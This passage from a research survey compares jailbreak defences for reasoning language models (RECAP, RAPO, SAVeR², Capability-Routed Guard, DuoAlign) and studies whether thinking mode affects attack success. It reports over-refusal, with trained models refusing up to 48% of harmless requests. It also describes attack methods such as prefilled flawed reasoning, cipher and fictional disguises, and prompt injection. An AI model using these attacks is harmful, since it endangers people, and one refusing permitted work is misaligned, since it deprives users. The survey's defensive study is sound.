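A model may also fail because its reasoning starts badly and never recovers. To test this, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, started one model's reasoning with the first 200 words of another's, a technique called prefilling. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% when it had to continue from the reasoning of a much less safe model. The least safe model's share rose from 14% to 51% when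 it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to RL that rewards correct final answers but gives models little practice at recovering from bad reasoning. Their method, RECAP, provides that practice by starting the trace with another model's flawed reasoning for half the safety-related training prompts. The flawed reasoning leads towards compliance on harmful requests and towards refusal on harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it departs from this reasoning. Training updates apply only to the words the model writes itself, so it does not learn to produce the flawed text.

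The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no flawed traces. None of the attacks in the later tests were in it. Peng and colleagues also ran the same RL on the same data without flawed traces, which isolates the effect of their idea. The ASRs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

- WildJailbreak: 76% originally, 27% after ordinary RL and 11% after RECAP.
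- Fortress, a second set of disguised requests: 39%, 31% and 13%.
- CodeAttack, averaged over three forms: 77%, 43% and 18%.
- ReNeLLM: 72%, 39% and 16%.
- GCG, the optimised-suffix attack: 70%, 29% and 12%.

RECAP improved on ordinary RL in every family. The source of the flawed traces mattered little, but they had to be flawed, since training with safe traces instead worked worse than training with none. Using flawed traces on every harmful prompt also reduced safety, because the model was no longer trained to start its own reasoning well.

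Peng and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker replaces the whole trace, and the model writes only the final answer. The RECAP-trained Llama model still answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary RL. In the other, the attacker repeatedly tells the model to start over and reinserts the flawed reasoning. After three rounds, the figures were 97% and 70%. These are good results against attackers who can edit the trace, but both attacks combine undisguised requests with the kind of interference that RECAP trains on. The 12% ASR for GCG is better evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar attack that searches for its weaknesses.

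Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, attribute successful jailbreaks to too little safety reasoning. They classified each sentence in the reasoning traces of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as related to safety or not. On the simplest of three levels of jailbreak, safety reasoning made up 55% of the trace when the model refused and 27% when the attack succeeded. On the most complex level, these shares fell to 25% and 6%, and the attack success rate was 58%, up from 9% on the simplest level.

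They support this with a simplified mathematical model. It treats a prompt as an average of one harmful concept *c₀* and *k* harmless ones that disguise it:

*x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)*.

As *k* grows, the harmful concept makes up a smaller part of the prompt. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed for a refusal then grows at least in proportion to *k*. The proof relies on a theory that language models learn from their context roughly as they would from training, which is a large simplification. The low share of safety reasoning in the measurements could also be a result of the decision to comply instead of its cause, because a model that has decided to comply spends the rest of its trace on the task.

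RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) trains the model to match the depth of its safety analysis to the complexity of the request. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to put this analysis in a separate paragraph at the start of its reasoning trace. During RL, a judge model rates the request as explicit, indirect or complex and rewards analysis of suitable depth. Overlong analysis of a simple request loses reward. A second reward covers the final answer. On WildJailbreak, RAPO lowered the ASR of a DeepSeek-distilled model from 68.7% to 5.6%. A later independent re-test of defences also includes RAPO.

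In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a different objection to earlier RL methods, which is that they give the trace and the answer a single safety score. A model can improve this score without reasoning any better about safety. They replace it with four rewards: for identifying the risk in the trace, keeping harmful content out of the whole response, making the trace and answer agree, and giving useful advice alongside a refusal. They call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them using written guidelines for each prompt, which is a looser standard than checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

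On 313 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model had an ASR of 0% under PAIR and 0.3% under PAP. On WildJailbreak, its ASR was 1.6%. In a separate test, the rates were 4% for GCG and 2% each for PAIR and TAP. The larger gain was in the reasoning trace, where the score on a benchmark that checks whether the reasoning correctly identifies the risks rose from 25% to 78%. The best other defence tested at that size scored 55%. The reward for harmless content contributed most to resistance, and without it the ASR on WildJailbreak was 34%.

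### A separate system that limits what the model sees

In *Capability-Routed Guard*, Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) built a defence for companies that use someone else's closed model and so cannot train it. They tested it on attacks that target reasoning models by hiding the harmful goal among apparently legitimate reasoning steps. They think most guards fail because the guards read the same misleading text as the model they protect.

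The Capability-Routed Guard system uses a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the user's actual task from the prompt. The smaller model also estimates whether an answer would give someone a harmful capability, and assigns a risk score from 0 to 5. The system blocks high-risk requests. It removes any misleading material it has identified from low-risk requests and passes them on to the main model. It does the same with medium-risk requests, but limits the main model to a small reasoning budget, on the theory that long reasoning helps these attacks succeed. Another component, TraceCheck, compares the response with the extracted task. If the main model refuses a request that the system rated harmless, a fallback model answers it briefly.

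Liu and colleagues tested five families of attack. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro include an earlier guard, IntentionReasoner, which reasons about the user's intent and rewrites risky requests:

- CoT-Hijacking, which surrounds the request with harmless reasoning, succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, 55% with IntentionReasoner and 12% with Capability-Routed Guard.
- Mousetrap, which uses a chain of transformations: 78%, 57% and 0%.
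- SEAL, which stacks several ciphers: 100%, 94% and 4%.
- AutoRAN, which searches automatically for an effective framing: 57%, 12% and 2%.
- FicDetail, which builds a detailed fictional setting: 97%, 3% and 0%.

IntentionReasoner almost eliminated the fictional attack but barely affected the cipher attack, so reasoning about intent did not protect against every kind of attack. Capability-Routed Guard kept the attack success rate at or below about 15% for every attack family on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, and below 17% on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

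The researchers also gave an attacker full knowledge of the guard's instructions and adapted CoT-Hijacking to them. More requests passed the first stage, but TraceCheck caught the additional harmful responses and the overall ASR did not change. Without TraceCheck, the ASR of the ordinary attack rose from 12% to 26%. The adaptive test covered one attack on one model, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it shows resistance to adaptive attackers in general.

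### Refusals and ordinary ability

Over-refusal affects the assessment of SAVeR² more than that of the other defences. Sun and colleagues trained one version without harmless prompts and another with them. The first refused 48% of harmless requests on average across three test sets, compared with 5% for the original model. The paper's main safety scores match this version's, so they apply to a model that refuses almost half of these harmless requests. The second version refused 22%, and its ASR on WildJailbreak was 4.4%, compared with 1.6% for the first version and 47% for the original model. The second version is more usable than the first and still safer than the original model, but it refuses over four times as many harmless requests as the original.

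ARMOR also became more cautious, and answered 86.0% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 96.8%. RECAP avoided this problem, plausibly because it gives the model practice at overriding needless refusals. The Llama model answered 90.4% of XSTest questions originally and 91.9% after RECAP, but only 78.0% after ordinary RL on the same data. Capability-Routed Guard raised refusals on XSTest from 11.4% to 12.0% for Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% for o4-mini.

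Answer-Then-Check did well on XSTest, where the RL version of Llama answered 99.2% of the questions, up from 93.6%. Cao and colleagues also tested harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The RL version of Qwen refused 11.2% of these, compared with 0.8% for the original, and Llama's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. Fine-tuning without RL caused almost no increase. Some of the RL versions' added resistance to disguised attacks therefore comes from refusing more requests that look like jailbreaks, even harmless ones.

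The effects on ordinary ability were mostly small but seldom zero. ARMOR lost three points on each of two mathematics benchmarks. ARMOR-Think, a variant that adds general reasoning after the safety check, scored higher than the original model. However, it was also trained on traces from a stronger reasoning model, so its gain doesn't show that the safety training did no harm to ability. Answer-Then-Check lowered Llama's average over mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 61.9% to 59.8%, and the RL version lowered it to 57.6%. Answer-Then-Check also made answers to mathematics problems longer, by about two-thirds for Qwen. Training the model to skip the check on ordinary questions removed most of the extra length.

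RECAP raised the Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 81.0% to 83.6% and left its score on harder competition problems unchanged. But most of RECAP's training set was mathematics problems, and Peng and colleagues report no scores for programming or general knowledge. Wei and colleagues say RAPO preserves general utility. Capability-Routed Guard doesn't alter the model, and a judge rated the model's answers to harmless questions slightly higher than before. Liu and colleagues did not run mathematics or programming benchmarks, where the reduced reasoning budget could affect scores.

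SAVeR² has the most explicit mechanism for protecting ability. At each training step, it calculates one gradient for safety, *gₛ*, and one for general reasoning, *gᵣ*. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

*g̃ₛ = gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ*.

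For example, if *gᵣ* is (1, 0) and *gₛ* is (−1, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2), which no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. Sun and colleagues prove that this removes the loss of reasoning performance to first order, meaning for very small steps. The guarantee is only approximate for the finite steps used in practice, and it covers only the kind of reasoning data used in training.

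The benchmark results fit that limited guarantee better than the paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, and its mathematics scores held up. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competitive programming problems, its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or about ten problems. The gradient correction helped, since scores without it were 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 points lower on MATH-500. These ability scores appear to come from the version without over-refusal training, because the paper pairs them with that version's safety scores.

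### How far the results can be compared

The table gives the results for each defence. The averages are simple means of the scores under attack and exclude plain requests. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Defence | Base model | Attacks seen in training | Attacks held out | Average ASR | Worst-family ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR, WildJailbreak, other collections | AutoDAN-Turbo, Adversarial Reasoning, JailbreakV, FlipAttack, DarkCite, Implicit Reference, CodeAttack | 1.7% | 8% (Adversarial Reasoning) |
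| Answer-Then-Check | Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak, PAIR, PAP, GPTFuzzer | TAP, ReNeLLM, DeepInception | 11%; with RL 0.8% | 30% (PAIR); with RL 3% (PAIR) |
| RECAP | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | None; flawed traces only | WildJailbreak, Fortress, CodeAttack, ReNeLLM, GCG | 15% | 21% (one form of CodeAttack) |
| RAPO | DeepSeek-distilled model | Jailbreaks at three levels of complexity | – | 5.6% (WildJailbreak only) | – |
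| SAVeR², no over-refusal training | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B; size not reported for GCG and TAP | JailbreakHub, ALERT, WildGuardMix | PAIR, PAP, WildJailbreak, GCG, TAP | 1.7% | 4% (GCG) |
| SAVeR², with over-refusal training | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Same | PAIR, PAP, WildJailbreak | Not reported by attack | Not reported; 4.4% on WildJailbreak |
| Capability-Routed Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None; no training | CoT-Hijacking, Mousetrap, SEAL, AutoRAN, FicDetail | 3.6% | 12% (CoT-Hijacking) |
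| IntentionReasoner, tested by Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | Same five | 44% | 94% (SEAL) |

The table does not rank the defences, because the same attack can differ greatly in strength from one paper to the next. When running AutoDAN-Turbo on the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 96%, while Cao and colleagues measured 46%. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 150 attempts per request and counted high scores from GPT-4o as successes. Cao and colleagues used different requests, allowed 20 attempts in the final round and judged success with Llama Guard.

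The gap is even wider for PAIR. On the same undefended model, Zhao and colleagues measured 16% with a fixed set of PAIR prompts, while Cao and colleagues measured 89% with prompts written for that model. ARMOR's 1.6% and Answer-Then-Check's 30% on "PAIR" therefore come from very different tests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, PAIR hardly worked even without a defence, raising the ASR of the original 7-billion-parameter model from 48% on plain requests to 51% and slightly lowering that of a smaller model. A score of 0% against such a weak attack is weak evidence that a defence can handle disguised requests.

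The choice of judge can affect ASR as much as the choice of attack. Cao and colleagues scored the same responses with several judges. For the fine-tuned Llama model under PAIR, Llama Guard gave an ASR of 30% and the HarmBench classifier gave 10%. With the HarmBench classifier, TAP replaced PAIR as the most successful attack family, at 11%. The RL version was trained with Llama Guard as its reward, which could have made it look safer under that judge. But the HarmBench classifier also put its ASR below 1% in every family, so its advantage over the fine-tuned version is not just an effect of the judge.

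Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, particularly when only the defence changes. RECAP's advantage over ordinary RL is the clearest example, because both used the same data and base model and the gain appeared in all five families. Answer-Then-Check's small advantage over the imitation of deliberative alignment is also informative. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' figure of 95% for Answer-Then-Check under CoT-Hijacking is weak evidence about the trained model. They applied the method to Gemini, a closed model they could not fine-tune, so they tested the procedure without the training that Cao and colleagues consider necessary. How the trained defences would perform against these attacks on reasoning is still unknown.

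## Comparisons of models with and without reasoning

The defences described so far all add reasoning about safety. Other studies test whether reasoning in general makes a model harder to jailbreak. Researchers run the same attacks on a reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning, or on one model with its thinking mode switched on and then off, and compare the attack success rates (ASRs). A poor result for the reasoning models shows that developers can't rely on reasoning ability alone. It doesn't show that training on safety reasoning fails, because most of these models learned to reason for other purposes.

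Separately trained models with and without reasoning may also differ in size, age and safety data, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in robustness to reasoning. Comparing a single model with its reasoning switched on and off avoids most of this problem because the parameters stay the same, although the developer may still have given the two modes different safety training.

### Three early model pairs

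*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three open-weight models without reasoning to three with it, all since superseded. The pairs were DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-49B. The study used garak, a testing tool that sends prepared attacks called probes and scores the replies. It ran 35 probes in seven categories and sampled each one three times per model.

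The reasoning models had an average ASR of 42.51%, and their partners 45.53%. The results by category vary far more:

| Category | Probes | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-attacks (TAP) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
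| Malware generation | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

Some of these categories are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The cross-site scripting probes test whether a model will produce web code that could steal a user's data, and the control-code probes test whether it will output characters that could hijack a terminal. Only TAP, suffixes and role-play match well-known jailbreak families, and the reasoning models did worse in all three. Their largest gain was in cross-site scripting, which is little evidence of whether they can recognise a disguised request.

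The effect of reasoning also varied by model family. TAP succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against DeepSeek-R1. With reasoning, its success rate doubled in the Qwen pair, from 40.7% to 81.5%, but fell in the Llama pair, from 48.1% to 25.9%. The suffix attack followed the same pattern. It never succeeded against the DeepSeek and Qwen models without reasoning, but succeeded more than 40% of the time against their reasoning counterparts. In the Llama pair, it succeeded 23.1% of the time against Meta's model and never against NVIDIA's reasoning model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that some reasoning models put too much effort into interpreting everything in a prompt, including a meaningless suffix. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the Llama results.

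### How the weighting changes the ranking

Role-play accounts for 17 of the 35 probes, while TAP and the suffix attack have one each. Weighting the seven categories equally gives an average of about 45.1% with reasoning and 44.4% without, which makes the reasoning models slightly more vulnerable overall. Weighting by the number of probes gives about 43.8% with reasoning and 47.2% without, close but not identical to the published averages.

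The ranking flips because of the two smallest categories, TAP and the suffix attack. Together they add 7.8 percentage points to the reasoning models' average relative to their partners' when categories count equally, but only 1.6 points when probes count equally. The right weighting depends on which attacks a system will face. An attacker who can choose a method will use whichever works best, so the large category differences matter more than a three-point difference in the average.

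Even those category differences rest on little data. Every TAP rate in the study is consistent with a count out of 27, which suggests nine prompts sampled three times each. The model pairs are also poorly matched. The two Llama models differ in size and come from different companies, and Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming while QwQ does not. Some of the 27-point drop in malware generation between the two Qwen models may reflect a coding model's tendency to write code.

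### Effects of the training that adds reasoning

Teaching a model to reason can damage its earlier safety training, whatever effect the reasoning itself has. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models made from them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning (RL), or distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

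After distillation, the models resisted 20% of attacks in a set of adversarial prompts, down from 80%. Elsewhere, SFT increased the toxicity score of the models' text from 17.7% to 41.9% under a neutral system prompt, and RL increased it to 31.4%. SFT also made the models refuse 82.7% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5%.

Kini and colleagues found that the problems were often larger when the new model's output probabilities had moved further from the original's. This fits the idea that training on reasoning overwrites some safety behaviour when the training data includes nothing to maintain it. Their summary chart makes the loss look more uniform than it is, because it takes safety results from the distilled models, ethics results from the SFT models and stereotyping results from the RL models.

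### One model with thinking on and off

Switchable models avoid much of this problem. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with four attacks on two sets of harmful requests. The ASR was higher with thinking on in 29 of the 32 comparisons, equal in one and lower in two. Both lower results were for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, under an attack that places examples of compliance in the prompt.

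The effect varied in size. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the first set of requests, switching thinking on raised the success rate of GCG, which optimises a suffix added to the request, from 0.8% to 9.2%. It raised the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, from 22.9% to 40.2%. The AutoDAN figures are almost identical for the two sets of requests at every model size, so they may not be separate measurements.

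Yang read the traces of successful attacks and found that the models often described a request as illegal or unethical and then answered it for "educational purposes". He also inserted an opening line of safety reasoning after the marker that starts the trace, which reduced AutoDAN's ASR on the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.2% to zero. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ASR fell only from 98.1% to 73.0% on one set of requests, but fell to 8.3% on the other. The content of the reasoning evidently matters as well as its presence, which is the premise of the trained defences.

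*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* found a larger effect. The study combined 520 harmful requests with six jailbreaks, including role-play, poems and instructions not to refuse. Turning thinking on raised the attack success rate from 24.4% to 48.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.7% to 57.9% for Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B. Even without a jailbreak, Pangu answered 25% of the harmful requests unsafely with thinking on, compared with 0.2% with it off.

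A system prompt describing the model as a safe assistant removed most of the difference between Qwen3-8B with and without thinking. The attack success rate fell to 9.2% with thinking and 1.2% without. When the researchers then added three examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, the rates rose to 22.4% and 3.1%. They attribute the higher rates with thinking to the many steps at which the model could reason its way to complying, but their experiments don't test this explanation.

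*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three other disguises on the same 520 requests. FlipAttack reverses text, PAP uses persuasion, and ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of typed characters. With thinking on, the models had a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the share of requests refused, so higher is safer. The DeepSeek columns compare two separate models.

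| Attack | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.3% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% | 36.0% | 28.5% |

Reasoning reduced refusals of disguised requests in eight of nine comparisons, by 1 to 35 points, but made almost no difference when requests were undisguised. The small difference between the DeepSeek models under FlipAttack is weak evidence, because both complied with nearly every request.

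Wu and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rates to "attention dilution". A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the words in its context, so a long trace leaves less for the original request. If that were the whole cause, repeating the request after the trace should restore the refusals. For Qwen3-8B, repeating it raised refusals by about seven points under FlipAttack and ArtPrompt and by less than one point under PAP. This closed the gap for ArtPrompt, but only a fifth of the gap for FlipAttack and almost none of it for PAP.

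Another possible explanation for the FlipAttack results is that a model without thinking refuses reversed text whatever its content, as Llama did with encoded text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. All 520 FlipAttack requests were harmful, so the results cannot rule this out. Ri and colleagues also compared thinking on and off when they re-tested several defences, but did not study jailbreaks directly.

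Across these studies, thinking tends to weaken resistance to jailbreaks in small open-weight models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies with jailbreak results include Qwen3-8B, and much of the evidence comes from that model.

### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, extended the comparison to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B on 384 difficult harmful inputs. Thinking raised the ASR by 19.7, 21.8 and 14.3 percentage points. On an easier set, the differences were 12.0, 12.0 and 5.6 points.

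On 25% to 31% of the difficult inputs, one of the two modes, thinking or non-thinking, answered safely and the other did not. Some of that disagreement is chance, since each mode gave only one sampled response. But chance alone should affect both modes about equally, and cases in which only the thinking mode failed were 3.8 to 5.9 times as common as cases in which only the non-thinking mode failed. Thinking still prevented failures on about 5% of the inputs.

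The models were more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests with thinking than without it. Wang and colleagues report a combined score for each mode, the harmonic mean of its safety rate and its answer rate on harmless requests that look suspicious. These scores imply over-refusal rates of roughly 3% with thinking and 13% without for Qwen3.5-4B, about 2% and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B, and about 6% and 16% for Gemma. Part of the safety gap may therefore reflect a different balance between caution and helpfulness, although the gain in answered harmless requests was generally smaller than the increase in ASR.

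### Training both modes together

Users can normally turn reasoning on or off, so an attacker will choose whichever mode is weaker. Safety training that covers only one mode may leave the other vulnerable to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues therefore developed DuoAlign, an RL method that trains both modes on the same inputs.

For each input, the model writes four responses with thinking and four without. On harmful inputs, a judge model gives each safe answer a reward of 0.6 and each unsafe one −1. Harmful content in a trace also loses reward, even when the final answer is safe. Standard RL methods of this kind then compare each reward with the average for its group:

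*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ*,

where *rᵢ* is the reward, *μ* the average and *σ* a measure of spread. A positive *Aᵢ* makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

This comparison fails when every response in a group is equally bad. If all four thinking responses are unsafe, each reward equals the average, *Aᵢ* is zero, and the model learns nothing. DuoAlign adds a second comparison whenever the mode without thinking has the higher average reward *μ_off*:

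*Aᵢ + 0.5 × (rᵢ − μ_off) / σ*.

Suppose all four responses without thinking are safe. The average *μ_off* is then 0.6, and the spread across all eight rewards is 0.8. The added term for each unsafe thinking response is 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1, so training now makes the model less likely to produce that response.

DuoAlign reduced the difference in attack success rate between the thinking and non-thinking modes to 2.8, 3.8 and 3.1 points for the three models on the difficult set. The share of harmful inputs that both modes handled safely rose from 40.5% to 67.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, with similar gains for the other two models. Average scores on five general benchmarks changed by no more than 0.2 points in either mode, except that Gemma lost 1.2 points in non-thinking mode. The thinking traces did not become shorter on average.

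The models also became more cautious, and the share of harmless requests that both modes answered fell by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The combined scores imply that over-refusal in the thinking mode rose to roughly 11% for the two Qwen models and 16% for Gemma, so the gap between the modes narrowed partly because the thinking mode became nearly as cautious as the non-thinking mode. Wang and colleagues' comparison with other methods shows that the ASR difference can be misleading on its own. A fine-tuning method called TiS left differences of only 1.3 to 3.4 points, but its models answered about a quarter or less of the harmless requests in both modes.

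An ablation on Qwen3.5-4B tested whether the thinking and non-thinking modes needed to be trained jointly. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of harmful inputs handled safely in both modes and the share of harmless inputs answered in both. The original model scored 55.1%, and the full method raised this to 75.2%. Training only the thinking mode provided about three-quarters of that gain, reaching 70.2%. Training both modes without comparing them did hardly any better, at 70.6%.

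### Newer pairs that favour reasoning

In tests of some commercial models, however, the reasoning version resisted jailbreaks better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5's thinking model avoided unsafe output 97.4% of the time on a jailbreak test adapted from StrongREJECT. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, which answers more quickly, did so 68.3% of the time, so the thinking model failed about one-twelfth as often.

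The October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 85.0%, so changes to the Instant model closed more than half of the gap in two months. Reasoning also did not consistently help in the card's other safety tests. In difficult conversations about mental health, the thinking model avoided unsafe output 46.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the October Instant model.

If GPT-5's thinking model was trained with deliberative alignment, as the o-series was, comparing the two GPT-5 models is closer to testing a reasoning-based defence than to testing reasoning in general. That could explain much of the difference between these results and those for the small open-weight models, though the two GPT-5 models may also differ in other ways.

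Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI models, also reported that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better. The improvement was clearest for framing attacks, which present a harmful request as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Its benchmark used well-documented jailbreaks on models from several developers. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of attacks, while most Google models resisted less than half, so a company's safety training could easily outweigh any effect of reasoning.

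Commercial models are becoming harder to compare cleanly with and without reasoning. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 97.6% on OpenAI's jailbreak test and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 96.7%, but this version of Instant can switch reasoning on by itself. GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), so it is not a control without reasoning either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting, and that the amount of reasoning at similarly labelled settings differs greatly between providers.

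## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Switching thinking on or off compares only two settings. Other researchers vary the reasoning budget over a wide range, keep the attack the same, and measure how the attack success rate (ASR) changes. If more thinking made a model safer, an operator could raise the budget when the stakes were high.

These experiments test models on harmful requests, prompt injection and rule-following. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. In rule-following tests, the attacker tries to make the model break a clear rule. Neither test requires the model to judge whether a request is harmful, so success at them does not show resistance to jailbreaks. In the 2025 experiments, longer thinking helped mostly with prompt injection and rule-following.

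### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini

Much of this research responds to an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers only raised the models' reasoning effort, which also improves performance on ordinary problems. They did not train the models against the attacks or, in the text experiments, warn them about the attacks. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as prompt length or number of tries, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) for each combination of reasoning effort and attacker resources.

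Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model received a mathematics problem and a block of text it was instructed to ignore. The attacker controlled this text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Each problem has one correct answer, so it is clear whether an attack worked.

When the attacker filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, more examples made the attack stronger. But for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate approached zero as thinking time increased. More thinking also helped against an attacker model that revised its attempts up to 25 times. The most powerful attack replaced words with numerical vectors tuned using the model's parameters, which ordinary users cannot do. Longer thinking reduced its success on nearly every task, but with enough of these vectors, the attack still worked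 well at the longest thinking times tested.

Zaremba and colleagues found similar results for prompt injection. They gave the model a question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. When the model thought for long enough, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

In some tests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose and then fell as the model thought for longer. An attacker who wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer failed when the model hardly thought, did better when it thought a little more, and failed again when it thought for longer still. The researchers believe the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. The same could happen with an encoded harmful request, which a model must decode before it can comply.

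### Harmful requests and unclear policies

Results for harmful requests depended on whether the attacker could adapt. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks. Scores on goodness@0.1, which counts only the most damaging 10% of responses to each request, improved almost steadily as thinking time increased.

The researchers then let an attacker model write any prompt that might obtain information relevant to the original request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. More thinking also made little visible difference when they put harmful requests in the past tense and added examples of compliance. That attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same requests in their original form.

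Zaremba and colleagues attribute these failures to unclear policies. The attacker model usually first removed any sign of bad intent, which left a question with legitimate uses. In one example from the past-tense test, the target model described in general terms how students had plagiarised without detection. The automated grader counted this as a successful attack, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer. They support their explanation with examples but do not report how many of the successful attacks it covers. Even if the target model followed its policy every time, an attacker who wanted the information still got it.

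Human testers found o1-preview moderately harder to jailbreak when it thought for longer. Forty people attacked the model at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
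| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of longer thinking, because all the prompts tried at level 1 had already jailbroken a model that thought for longer, while those tried at level 5 had jailbroken only models that thought for less time.

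### What extra thinking can improve

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell instructions from data.
2. A safety specification states what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification.
4. The model can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike its training data.

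Extra thinking only helps a model apply the specification, and the researchers do not claim that it solves even that problem completely. The arithmetic tests meet the other conditions by design, because the untrusted text is marked and the prompt states a clear rule. With harmful requests, the model must know the policy from training, which is the purpose of deliberative alignment. Even then, the policy may not settle the case, and more thinking cannot supply a missing rule.

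An attacker can also target how long a model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to mislead, but the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. Operators could flag unusually short reasoning traces as a possible sign of this attack.

At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. This does not prove that long reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could cause both. But an attacker may benefit from prolonging a model's reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of one such attack, whose success rate rose from 27% to at least 80% as reasoning lengthened.

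### Twelve open-weight models

OpenAI's study did not explain in detail how it controlled thinking time, and outsiders could not repeat it on the same models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters each. These included Qwen3, DeepSeek-distilled and Phi models, and two models trained on the STAR-1 safety traces. Wu and Xiang's group is not the one that proposed attention dilution.

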